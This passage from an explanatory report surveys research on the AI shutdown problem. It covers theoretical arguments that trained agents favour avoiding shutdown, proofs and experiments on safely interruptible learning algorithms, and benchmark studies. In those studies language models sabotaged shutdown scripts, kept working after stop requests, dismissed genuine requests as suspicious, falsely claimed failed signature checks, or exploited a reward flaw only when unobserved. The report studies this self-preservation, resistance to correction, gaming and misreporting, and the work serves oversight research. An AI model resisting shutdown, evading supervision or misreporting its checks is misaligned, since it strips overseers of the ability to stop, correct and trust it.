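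Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They take any goal that fits the training and favours shutting down, and swap the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to a state the agent could visit repeatedly by continuing. The new goal fits the training equally well, because training included neither state, but it favours continuing, because the agent can collect the higher value repeatedly. If n states allow this swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states.

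The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal and that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely. It also assumes that the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards and that continuing leads only to states it never visited in training. The invoice agent wouldn't meet the last condition, because if it ignored a stop request, it would go back to paying invoices, which is probably what it did throughout its training.

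### Objections to the argument

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but disputes a stronger claim that supports many arguments about existential risk. The claim is that it is difficult to build a competent agent that would let people shut it down when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

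Thorstad first objects that the instrumental argument is based on one goal at a time. Continuing may help an agent pay invoices, but the agent may also have the goal of respecting what people want, so whether it resists depends on all its goals and their weights. In the first version of the invoice calculation, resisting gains 55 points, so an agent that valued obedience at 60 points would comply.

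The best reply is that Thornley's theorem already allows for many goals, since it concerns the agent's preferences after weighing them all. Adding a goal helps only if it changes which outcome the agent prefers or makes the agent care about the interference itself. Thornley also warns that an aversion to resisting that is strong enough in training may be too weak when the agent later meets an unusually good opportunity. If the invoice agent's task became worth 200 points, resisting would gain it 115 points, more than the 60 it gets for obedience. Thorstad is still right that the argument can't show that almost every agent will resist, because it doesn't establish how much weight agents give each goal.

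Thorstad also argues that preferences can depend on a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing may do harm, and it makes continuing disobedient. An agent that cares about disobedience violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to it.

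The evidence in a stop request can be enough on its own to make stopping the agent's better choice. Suppose the invoice agent loses 500 points if it sends money to a fraudster, and the director's stop request raises its estimate of that risk from almost nothing to 20%. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20 points, so the agent does better to stop. But the request has this effect only if the agent's goal penalizes fraud and the agent treats the request as a sign of it. If the director is halting the run to free the machine for another job, the request is not evidence of harm.

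An agent that prefers to obey requests may also try to prevent them from being made. A dog that always drops food when told to may still prefer to eat where its owner can't see. An invoice agent could obey every stop request and still send the reassuring reports that make a request less likely. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires an agent not to prevent requests, so willingness to comply with them is only part of a solution.

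Training could try to make the agent averse to all interference with attempts to halt it. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result, because an agent could interfere in many ways, such as hiding its behaviour, misleading people, making threats, getting other agents to help or building a decoy button. Training against each method might produce a set of narrow aversions instead of a general one. Thorstad answers that an agent needs this special training only if it is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which Thornley has not shown. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but an agent need only value finishing a little too much to resist an ordinary halt.

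Thorstad's remaining objection to the general argument is that an agent that resists being halted in some tasks won't necessarily resist in catastrophic ones. An agent that ignores a halt to finish some paperwork may still stop if continuing would kill people, since a catastrophe would defeat most of the goals it is likely to have. Thorstad notes that the most comprehensive experiment so far involved no significant harm.

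The strongest answer to this objection is that the agent may not recognise the catastrophe. People most need to halt an agent when its judgment is wrong, and an agent that has the facts wrong will underestimate the harm of continuing. An invoice agent that can't tell forged bank details from real ones will see nothing unusual in the next payment, however bad the consequences. Resistance in ordinary tasks could therefore carry over to disasters, though this doesn't show how likely that is. The objection also matters less in ordinary use, because a company has good reason to want to be able to stop an invoice run even if the worst outcome is a few lost payments.

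Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Similarly, AI models learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so an agent that has learned to honour requests in training will probably honour an unfamiliar one. Krakovna and Kramar present their assumption as a simplification and ask for further work on how realistic it is. Training that includes few stop requests still gives developers little assurance of how the agent will respond to one, a more modest concern that Thorstad also considers reasonable.

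## Can a learning agent be made indifferent to interruptions?

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 points a step on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

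The owner interrupted the robot only to keep it dry. The rewards were right for the job, but the robot learned to treat the interruptions as part of the job.

Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, an obvious remedy, can also mislead the agent. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that chooses between one option worth 1/3 of a point on average and another worth 1/2 (ignoring discounting). The worse option sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs. If the developer deletes those episodes, the worse option appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent switches to it and is interrupted more often.

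A company could make the same mistake by training its invoice agent only on runs that nobody halted. If people often halt runs in which the agent skips the check against the purchase order, the remaining runs that skip it would mostly be ones where skipping it did no harm.

### Interruptions as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong interrupt an agent by temporarily replacing its policy with another, leaving its observations and rewards unchanged. The agent learns from the resulting actions as though it had chosen them itself. A poor result then counts against the forced action, not against going to the place where the interruption happened.

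Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The trigger, I, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far. It might be 1 after an operator presses a button and 0 otherwise.
- The probability bound, θ, is the chance that a trigger of 1 takes effect.
- The interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the actions during the interruption, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff.

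If π is the agent's own policy, the agent actually follows this mixture:

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

If θ is 0.9, one in ten button presses does nothing, on average. This is odd for a stop button, but the proofs rely on it, at least early on, so that the agent can still explore. The designers raise θ towards 1 over time.

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not, in the long run, teach it to avoid or seek them. At each step of the agent's actual history, interruptions included, the formal definition compares the most that any policy could earn from that point with what the agent's own policy would earn, assuming no further interruptions. For any trigger and any interruption policy, there must be a schedule that raises θ to 1 while still letting this difference shrink to zero over time. A weaker version requires only that the average difference shrink to zero.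 In either version, the agent eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again, even after many interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition of interruptibility covers only what interruptions teach the agent, which is much narrower than how people now use the word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, defines it as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with the agent unable to tamper with the controls. MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was associated, describes Orseau and Armstrong's definition as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. The definition concerns an agent's indifference to people overriding its everyday behaviour, whereas Soares and colleagues' earlier work concerned indifference to people changing its goals.

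### Why the highest reward is the wrong target

An agent that earns as much as it can despite interruptions may not be safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state environment. In state 1, action a earns 1 point and takes the agent to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves it in state 1. In state 2, action a also earns 1 point, but an interruption there forces the agent to take action b, which earns nothing. The discount factor, γ, is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value.

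Without interruptions, always taking action a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points. Always taking b is worth 0.9 times as much, or 1.8.

Now suppose that interruptions take effect in state 2 at least half the time. The policy that was worth 2 points is now worth no more than:

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The first term is the point earned in state 1. The second is a 50% chance of a point in state 2, discounted by one step. The third is an upper bound that counts every later point as earned. Staying in state 1 is still worth 1.8, because no interruptions happen there. The agent that maximises its actual reward therefore never enters state 2, just as the warehouse robot never goes outside. Its policy is worth 0.2 points less than the best uninterrupted policy, and this difference never shrinks.

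A safely interruptible agent must therefore keep entering state 2, even though it would get more reward by staying away.

### Two ways to learn from an interruption

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard reinforcement learning methods. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted reward the agent will earn if it takes a in s and then continues acting. After each action, they update the entry using the reward r and the next state s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves.

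Q-learning updates the entry like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over all the actions a′ that the agent could take in the next state. Sarsa instead uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes there:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including any interruptions.

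Suppose that one agent of each kind has learned the correct values for the two-state world without interruptions:

| State | Value of action a | Value of action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

The agent takes action a in state 1, earns 1 point and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take b. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two methods update the value of taking a in state 1 as follows:

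- Q-learning: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2
- Sarsa: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95

Q-learning leaves the value unchanged because the best action in state 2 is still a, even though the agent did not get to take it. Sarsa lowers the value because it uses the forced action. After two more interruptions like this one, Sarsa's value is about 1.86, below the 1.9 for action b, so the agent begins to prefer staying in state 1.

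From the forced action, the Q-learning agent learns only that b is worth 1 in state 2. That value is the same whether or not anybody interrupts the agent, and it gives the agent no reason to avoid state 2.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. Their version, Safe Sarsa, draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action forced by an interruption. In the example, that policy would nearly always pick a, so the value would stay close to 2.

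### What the proofs require

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible, and that ordinary Sarsa does not meet even the weaker version of the definition. The two positive results depend on several conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time.
- The rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
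- The learning rates add up to infinity for each state and action, but their squares do not. The agent therefore never stops learning too early, yet its estimates settle down.
- The agent chooses random actions less and less often, but still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition requires θ to stay below 1. If the button always worked in state 2, the agent could never take action a there and would never learn its value. One schedule that satisfies the condition is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, the button fails half the time on the fourth visit and 1% of the time on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

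*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) objects that requiring interruptions to be random rules out scheduled ones, which can significantly constrain training. The slow schedules may not always be necessary, though, because they guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. An agent that is seldom interrupted has plenty of other chances to explore.

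The invoice run fails the first condition because the agent cannot return to the state before it made a payment. It could not meet the last condition either, since no company would let an agent try every possible wrong payment even once. *The Veto Variable* describes the guarantee as specific to certain algorithms and true only in the limit, so the guarantee puts no bound on how biased an agent might be after a year of training.

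A Q-learning agent may still behave well without the guarantee, because its update leaves out the effect of future interruptions from the first step, not just in the limit. Endless exploration is needed mainly for the agent to learn the task correctly. In a finite run, however, interruptions can affect which states the agent visits, and so how much it learns about each one.

### An ideal agent

Orseau and Armstrong also ask whether a far more capable agent could be safely interruptible. They reject AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans ahead using every computable model of its environment, because it may never learn to act optimally unless it explores more. They instead use a design by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. This agent has a list of all computable environments that involve no chance, and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history.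 It occasionally acts at random for a while in case its model is wrong.

With slightly more exploration and one other small change, this agent meets the weaker version of the definition. In outline, if following a wrong model noticeably reduces the agent's reward, some short sequence of actions will show that the model is wrong. The agent's bursts of random actions grow longer over time, and infinitely many of them are not interrupted. Eventually one of these uninterrupted bursts contains that sequence, and the agent discards the model.

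Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. But the schedule in the proof is extremely slow. It sets θ to 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so the button still fails 7% of the time after a million steps. The failure rate takes more than 10⁴³ steps to fall to 1%.

The exploration could also be disastrous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are sure to become optimal in any computable environment, including ones that involve chance. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action it has neglected might turn out to be the best. They prove that, assuming the agent cannot secure almost the maximum reward forever, it will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, which they count as incapacitation.

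These definitions compare an agent only with the best policy from its present position, so an agent that ruins its own prospects can still count as optimal. For example, an invoice agent that had emptied the company's account would meet the standard if no policy could do better from there.

### The off-switch test

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested the theory on agents that used small neural networks instead of tables. Each agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, and lost a point for every step. The route passed through a cell where, half the time, an interruption held the agent in place until the episode ended, after 100 steps at most. The agent could first detour to a button that disabled the interruption, but the researchers wanted it to ignore the button and go straight to the goal.

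They tested two algorithms. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a more elaborate version of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicts. But to get this result, the researchers had to change Rainbow's code slightly. When an interruption overrode the agent's move, the modified code recorded the move that took place instead of the one the agent had proposed. Otherwise, Rainbow would have trained on data in which the proposed move sometimes left the agent stuck, which would have given it an incentive to avoid the cell. Off-policy learning therefore makes an agent indifferent to interruptions only if the developer records them as the agent's own actions.

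In another test, the same indifference was a weakness. The agent could drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to the goal, but would then move at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning values each state as if the agent will choose the best actions from then on. With the Sarsa update instead, Rainbow learned to avoid the flask.

### It depends on what the algorithm optimises

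Leike and colleagues attributed these differences to off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this is not quite right. They extend the theory from interruptions to anything that changes an agent's actions, such as a safety filter, physical damage or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. They then ran four algorithms on small versions of the off-switch and whisky tests:

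| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that actually took place | Yes | No |
| An evolution strategy | The total reward of each policy it tries | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa uses the same update as Safe Sarsa and leaves the off switch alone, even though it is on-policy. Whether an agent interferes with the switch depends on whether the quantity its algorithm optimises includes the effect of the interruptions. No algorithm passed both the off-switch and whisky tests, because each either took account of changes to its actions or ignored them. A developer can avoid this problem by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the off switch as a change to the agent's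 actions, but must know in advance which effects belong in each category.

Langlois and Everitt also tested how the algorithms responded to oversight. The agent could choose a real task that gave 2 points for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the task began, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour. If the agent exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to work honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching them.

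These two earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be the best to have, because their misbehaviour was obvious. The result also shows a drawback of indifference, since the agent does not learn from an interruption that it has done something wrong. If a company halts an indifferent invoice agent for paying a fraudster, the company must also correct the reward, or the agent will value such payments as much as before.

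### Several agents learning at once

A group of agents can learn to avoid interruptions even if each one uses a safe algorithm. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars, Adam's in front and Bob's behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars are still learning, and are rewarded for reaching their destination quickly and penalized for driving too close to the car in front. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he is now afraid to use them, even on a snowy road.

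With several learning agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so Orseau and Armstrong's comparison with a single optimal policy no longer works. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions do not prevent full exploration and do not affect how the agents update their values. The second requirement means that, given the same state, actions and current values, the probability of each possible update must not depend on θ, the probability of interruption.

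Q-learning agents meet this standard if each observes all the others' actions and learns a value for every combination of actions. The number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. Four sub-agents with ten possible actions each would have 10,000 combinations to evaluate in every state.

Agents that track only their own actions are not indifferent to each other's interruptions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The first agent rarely earns a point by choosing 0, but it can't detect that the second agent's interruptions are the cause, so they affect what it learns.

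El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and having them all discard the interrupted steps. Deleting data works here because the chance of an interruption depends only on the state and the agents' choices, not on how the step turns out. In the LessWrong example, the developer deleted episodes because of their outcomes.

The proof covers agents that store their values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and warn that a network may learn too much from the states that interruptions push the agent into.

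### Agents that know about the switch

The theorems address what agents learn from interruptions. Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, objects that they do not cover an agent that foresees an interruption before experiencing one. Changing how such an agent learns from past interruptions does not remove its incentive to keep running.

Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent does plan ahead, so the objection needs some qualification. The agent ignores future interruptions because its models describe only the environment, and the interruption scheme is part of the agent. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this approach works only if the states the agent reasons about include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. The invoice agent might well violate this condition. If it found the script that halts it, its plans could take the script into account.

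*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies agents that maximise a single expected reward and whose possible actions include shutting down. It proves that no such reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for an agent with a shutdown button across the environments it considers. This is consistent with the results for Q-learning, because an interrupted Q-learning agent doesn't maximise the reward it receives. In the two-state world, it gets less than 1.75 points when it could get 1.8.

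In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when an agent's best policy would let a person switch it off. They describe their results as complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's, which show when switching an agent off does not distort its learning.

Even a perfectly indifferent agent could disable its off switch by accident, because it has no reason to protect the switch. An agent processing invoices might run short of memory and end every process it didn't recognise, including the one that monitors it.

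Indifference also gives an agent no reason to prepare for a halt. If it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, it gains nothing by saving its notes or by making sure no payment is left half-finished at the end of the day. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem when they discuss scheduled interruptions, such as one at two o'clock every night. The agent should then prepare its work for the interruption without resisting it, which they say may need a completely different solution. This is a serious limitation for long tasks, because the company wants the agent to consider halts when it saves its work but not when it decides whether to let one happen.

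Ending the run also differs from the temporary interruptions in the theory. If a halt ends the learning episode too, the agent loses all the reward it could have earned later, and there is no forced action to which that loss can be attributed. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it continues to earn reward. This works only while the agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, which is hard to ensure for an agent that reads real emails and bank records.

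### Policy-gradient methods

Developers who train language-model agents by reinforcement learning mostly use policy-gradient methods, which none of the positive theorems cover. These methods adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, uses the total reward the agent earned after each action. In the two-state world, a run that begins with action a and is interrupted at the next step earns at most 1.5 points, while a run that stays in state 1 earns 1.8. With enough interruptions, training would tend to favour staying in state 1.

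Leike and colleagues state that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible without modification, and their test of A2C, a policy-gradient method, is consistent with this. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE, another policy-gradient method, in one small experiment. They found that it behaved differently from the four other algorithms, but left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

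Hudson tested a standard actor-critic method, related to A2C, on a harder version of the off-switch grid. Shutdown signals could come from an authorised or an unauthorised source, and a separate button disabled each kind. The agent was supposed to block only the unauthorised signals and go on to the goal, accepting an authorised signal if one came. It almost never did this. Forcing it to obey every authorised signal did not solve the problem. Rewarding it for receiving authorised signals also failed, roughly as Soares and colleagues' argument about shutdown rewards would suggest.

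These results matter only if interruptions affect the agent's training. The invoice agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so it would learn nothing lasting from the halt at invoice 217. But if the developer later trained the next version on records of the company's runs, scoring the halted runs as failures could teach it to avoid halts, and leaving them out could create the bias in the LessWrong example.

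## How often do language-model agents fail to stop when told to?

Training could teach an agent to avoid halts, but theory alone can't show whether it has done so in today's language models. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tested this in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. They told the models to keep fetching problems until a "done" message arrived, according to Macao News. After the third problem, the model saw a notice that fetching the next one would shut down the machine. The researchers ran the test both with and without telling the models beforehand to allow the shutdown.

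Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which each model did so:

| Model | Told to allow the shutdown | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 7 | 79 |
| OpenAI codex-mini | 12 | 30 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

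A hundred runs are too few to tell whether o3 or codex-mini was worse when told to allow the shutdown. A model that complied in all 100 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. But the extra sentence had far too large an effect on o3 to be chance.

Thorstad describes a larger, later Palisade study of 13 models. Without the extra sentence, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said the instruction took priority over all others.

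Thorstad isn't surprised by the high rates of resistance without the instruction, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to see a shutdown as more than an interruption. That is fair, but companies may not prepare their agents for a halt either. The invoice agent's standing instructions could cover purchase orders in detail and never mention stopping. Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. He notes that most of the resistance that remained with the instruction came from a single model, and he cites later work at Google DeepMind in which clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

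The shutdown in Palisade's test was forced, so the model only had to let it happen. The results therefore measure active interference. They don't show how often an agent keeps working after someone asks it to stop, which is a more ordinary failure.

### Adding a stop request to recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary failures to stop. Its method can turn almost any recording of an agent at work into a test. The researchers cut the recording off at a chosen point, add a stop request and give the shortened history to the model they want to test. A model works only from the text it receives, so it can continue another agent's run as if it had done the earlier steps itself.

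The instructions allow the model to respond to a stop request by stopping, postponing the stop, refusing, or asking for a check on who sent the request. The model can also ignore these options and issue more task commands, which the software records but does not carry out.

The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of faults in real open-source software that the agent has to repair.
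- Terminal-Bench 2 consists of difficult tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands.
- SWE-chat consists of recordings of developers working with coding agents. The researchers replayed these inside Claude Code.

They tested seven models on every task, with six wordings of the request at ten points each, which makes 63,000 tests. This table shows how often each model failed to comply:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
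|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

The averages depend heavily on which models were tested. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi produced about 94% of the roughly 1,200 non-compliant responses in the experiment. Grok 4.6 almost always complied, although Grok 4 had been the least compliant model in Palisade's study. The two tests differ too much for this to prove that xAI fixed the problem.

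Non-compliance normally means any response to a stop request other than stopping, including silently carrying on. In these results, Biyani and colleagues count postponements, refusals and further work on the task, but put most empty or unreadable replies in a separate category. With those replies included, the models failed to stop in 3.2% of tests on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat. These higher figures probably matter more to an operator, because the agent is still running when the harness receives an unreadable reply.

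Differences in failure rate between the three collections are hard to interpret because each collection has its own format for the model's replies, its own scoring rules, and its own way of delivering the stop request. On SWE-bench the request replaces the output of the agent's last command, on Terminal-Bench it appears below that output, and on SWE-chat it arrives as a new message from the user. Qwen failed 13 times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, and any of these variations could have contributed.

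### Wording and timing

All six requests told the agent to stop work, and five of them told it to do so immediately. They differed in who seemed to be asking and why:

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request to stop, with no reason | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| A human overseer has ordered an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| A production system is down and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
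| A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| The team that asked for the task has cancelled it | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The message cancelling the task worked best in all three collections, perhaps because it leaves the agent with nothing to finish. No single wording did worst in all three, but the message about the budget did worst on SWE-bench, where some agents treated it as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote in one response, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

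The poor result for the plain request on SWE-chat is almost entirely due to Qwen, which produced 91 of the 96 failures. Many of these were probably mistakes. In nearly half of the failures the researchers could classify, the agent agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but selected "postpone" instead of "stop". Qwen's worst result was on Terminal-Bench, where it failed to comply with 27.5% of the requests about a production system.

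The effect of timing also varied by dataset. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% when the request came in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% when it came in the last tenth, and agents were more likely to claim they were nearly finished towards the end. On Terminal-Bench, the failure rate was highest just after the middle, at 4.5%, and fell to 1.9% in the last tenth. Qwen's rate there fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it less often treated the requests as suspicious. On SWE-chat, timing made almost no difference.

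These positions are measured in messages, not work done. Every invoice takes the same four steps, so a halt at invoice 217 of 400 would be a little past the middle of the run by either measure. But in a programming task, the last tenth of the messages might contain most of the progress or none of it.

### The reasons the agents gave

Biyani and colleagues had another language model read the non-compliant responses and assign one stated reason to each:

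| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The agent accepts the request, but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| The agent reads the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
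| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

Agents gave different reasons for not complying depending on how the request was worded. On Terminal-Bench, when agents did not comply with the message about a production system, they called the request suspicious 71% of the time, and the message does resemble a trick. They rarely doubted the scheduler's signal as strongly. When they did not comply with that signal, they said 48% of the time that the task came first.

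Most agents that failed to comply with a stop request did not say so and simply issued another command for the task. Open postponements or refusals made up only 17% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. A company that searched its invoice agent's messages for refusals would therefore miss most of the failures. It would do better to check whether any tool call followed the stop request.

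Some behavior that the scoring counts as non-compliance might be welcome elsewhere. If the director's request reached the invoice agent just after payment 217, an agent that entered the payment in the ledger and then stopped would fail this test, because its first response was more work. In the recorded programming tasks, the requests asked for an immediate stop, and stopping did no damage comparable to leaving a payment unrecorded. A company that wants its agent to tidy up first needs to say so in the request and use a test that distinguishes tidying up from continuing the task.

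The reasons agents gave may not be their real ones. The model that read the responses judged only what the agents had written, and some of that was false. In about 20 cases, agents justified continuing by claiming that the sender's signature was invalid or that they could not confirm it, although no check had failed.

### Checking who sent the request

An agent has some reason to be suspicious of an unsigned stop request, because anyone could have sent it. In the ShutdownMod experiment, agents could use a digital signature to verify who sent the request.

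The operator signs the request with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. Before the test begins, the model's instructions include a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the operator's public key. The signature covers the wording of the request, the time and the task, so the check fails if anyone alters a signed request or attaches it to another task. If the model asks for a check, the controller, the part of the harness that handles shutdowns, examines the signature and reports the result. The model then has one more chance to respond. The check is optional and does not itself stop anything.

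Claude Fable 5 checked between 83% and 100% of requests, depending on the collection, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol checked between 7% and 23% and usually stopped without checking. Both very rarely failed to comply, so a model doesn't need to check a request to obey it.

A successful check did not guarantee a stop either. In one example from the experiment, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the signature, but agents had confirmed the signature in 74% of all SWE-chat tests. They failed to comply in about 1.1% of the tests with a confirmed signature and 2.0% of the others. Because the agents chose when to check, this difference may reflect which models checked or which requests prompted them to.

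In the benchmark tests, every completed check confirmed that the request was genuine, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do when a check fails. The signature also doesn't protect a model that stops without checking it, as GPT-5.6-Sol usually did. A company could avoid relying on the model to check by having the harness verify every stop request first and pass on only the genuine ones. The harness can also force a stop if the agent doesn't respond to a confirmed request.

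### What happened without the check

The researchers had earlier run the same six requests on the two benchmarks with no signature, no named operator and no way for the agents to check them. Non-compliance was much higher in those runs. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, compared with 11.7% when it could check, and Claude Fable 5's was 23%, compared with zero.

Part of this increase comes from a change in the scoring. In the runs without a check, the researchers counted every response other than a stop, a postponement or a refusal as silent non-compliance, including the unreadable replies that they had put in a separate category in the main experiment. A fairer comparison is the share of Terminal-Bench responses in which the agent did not stop, for whatever reason:

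| Model | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Counted this way, Fable 5's failure rate nearly quadrupled from 6.1%, rather than rising from zero. DeepSeek did far better without the check, possibly because the extra rules for replying gave it more ways to produce an unreadable reply. Averaged over the seven models, the rate of failure to stop roughly doubled, from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench.

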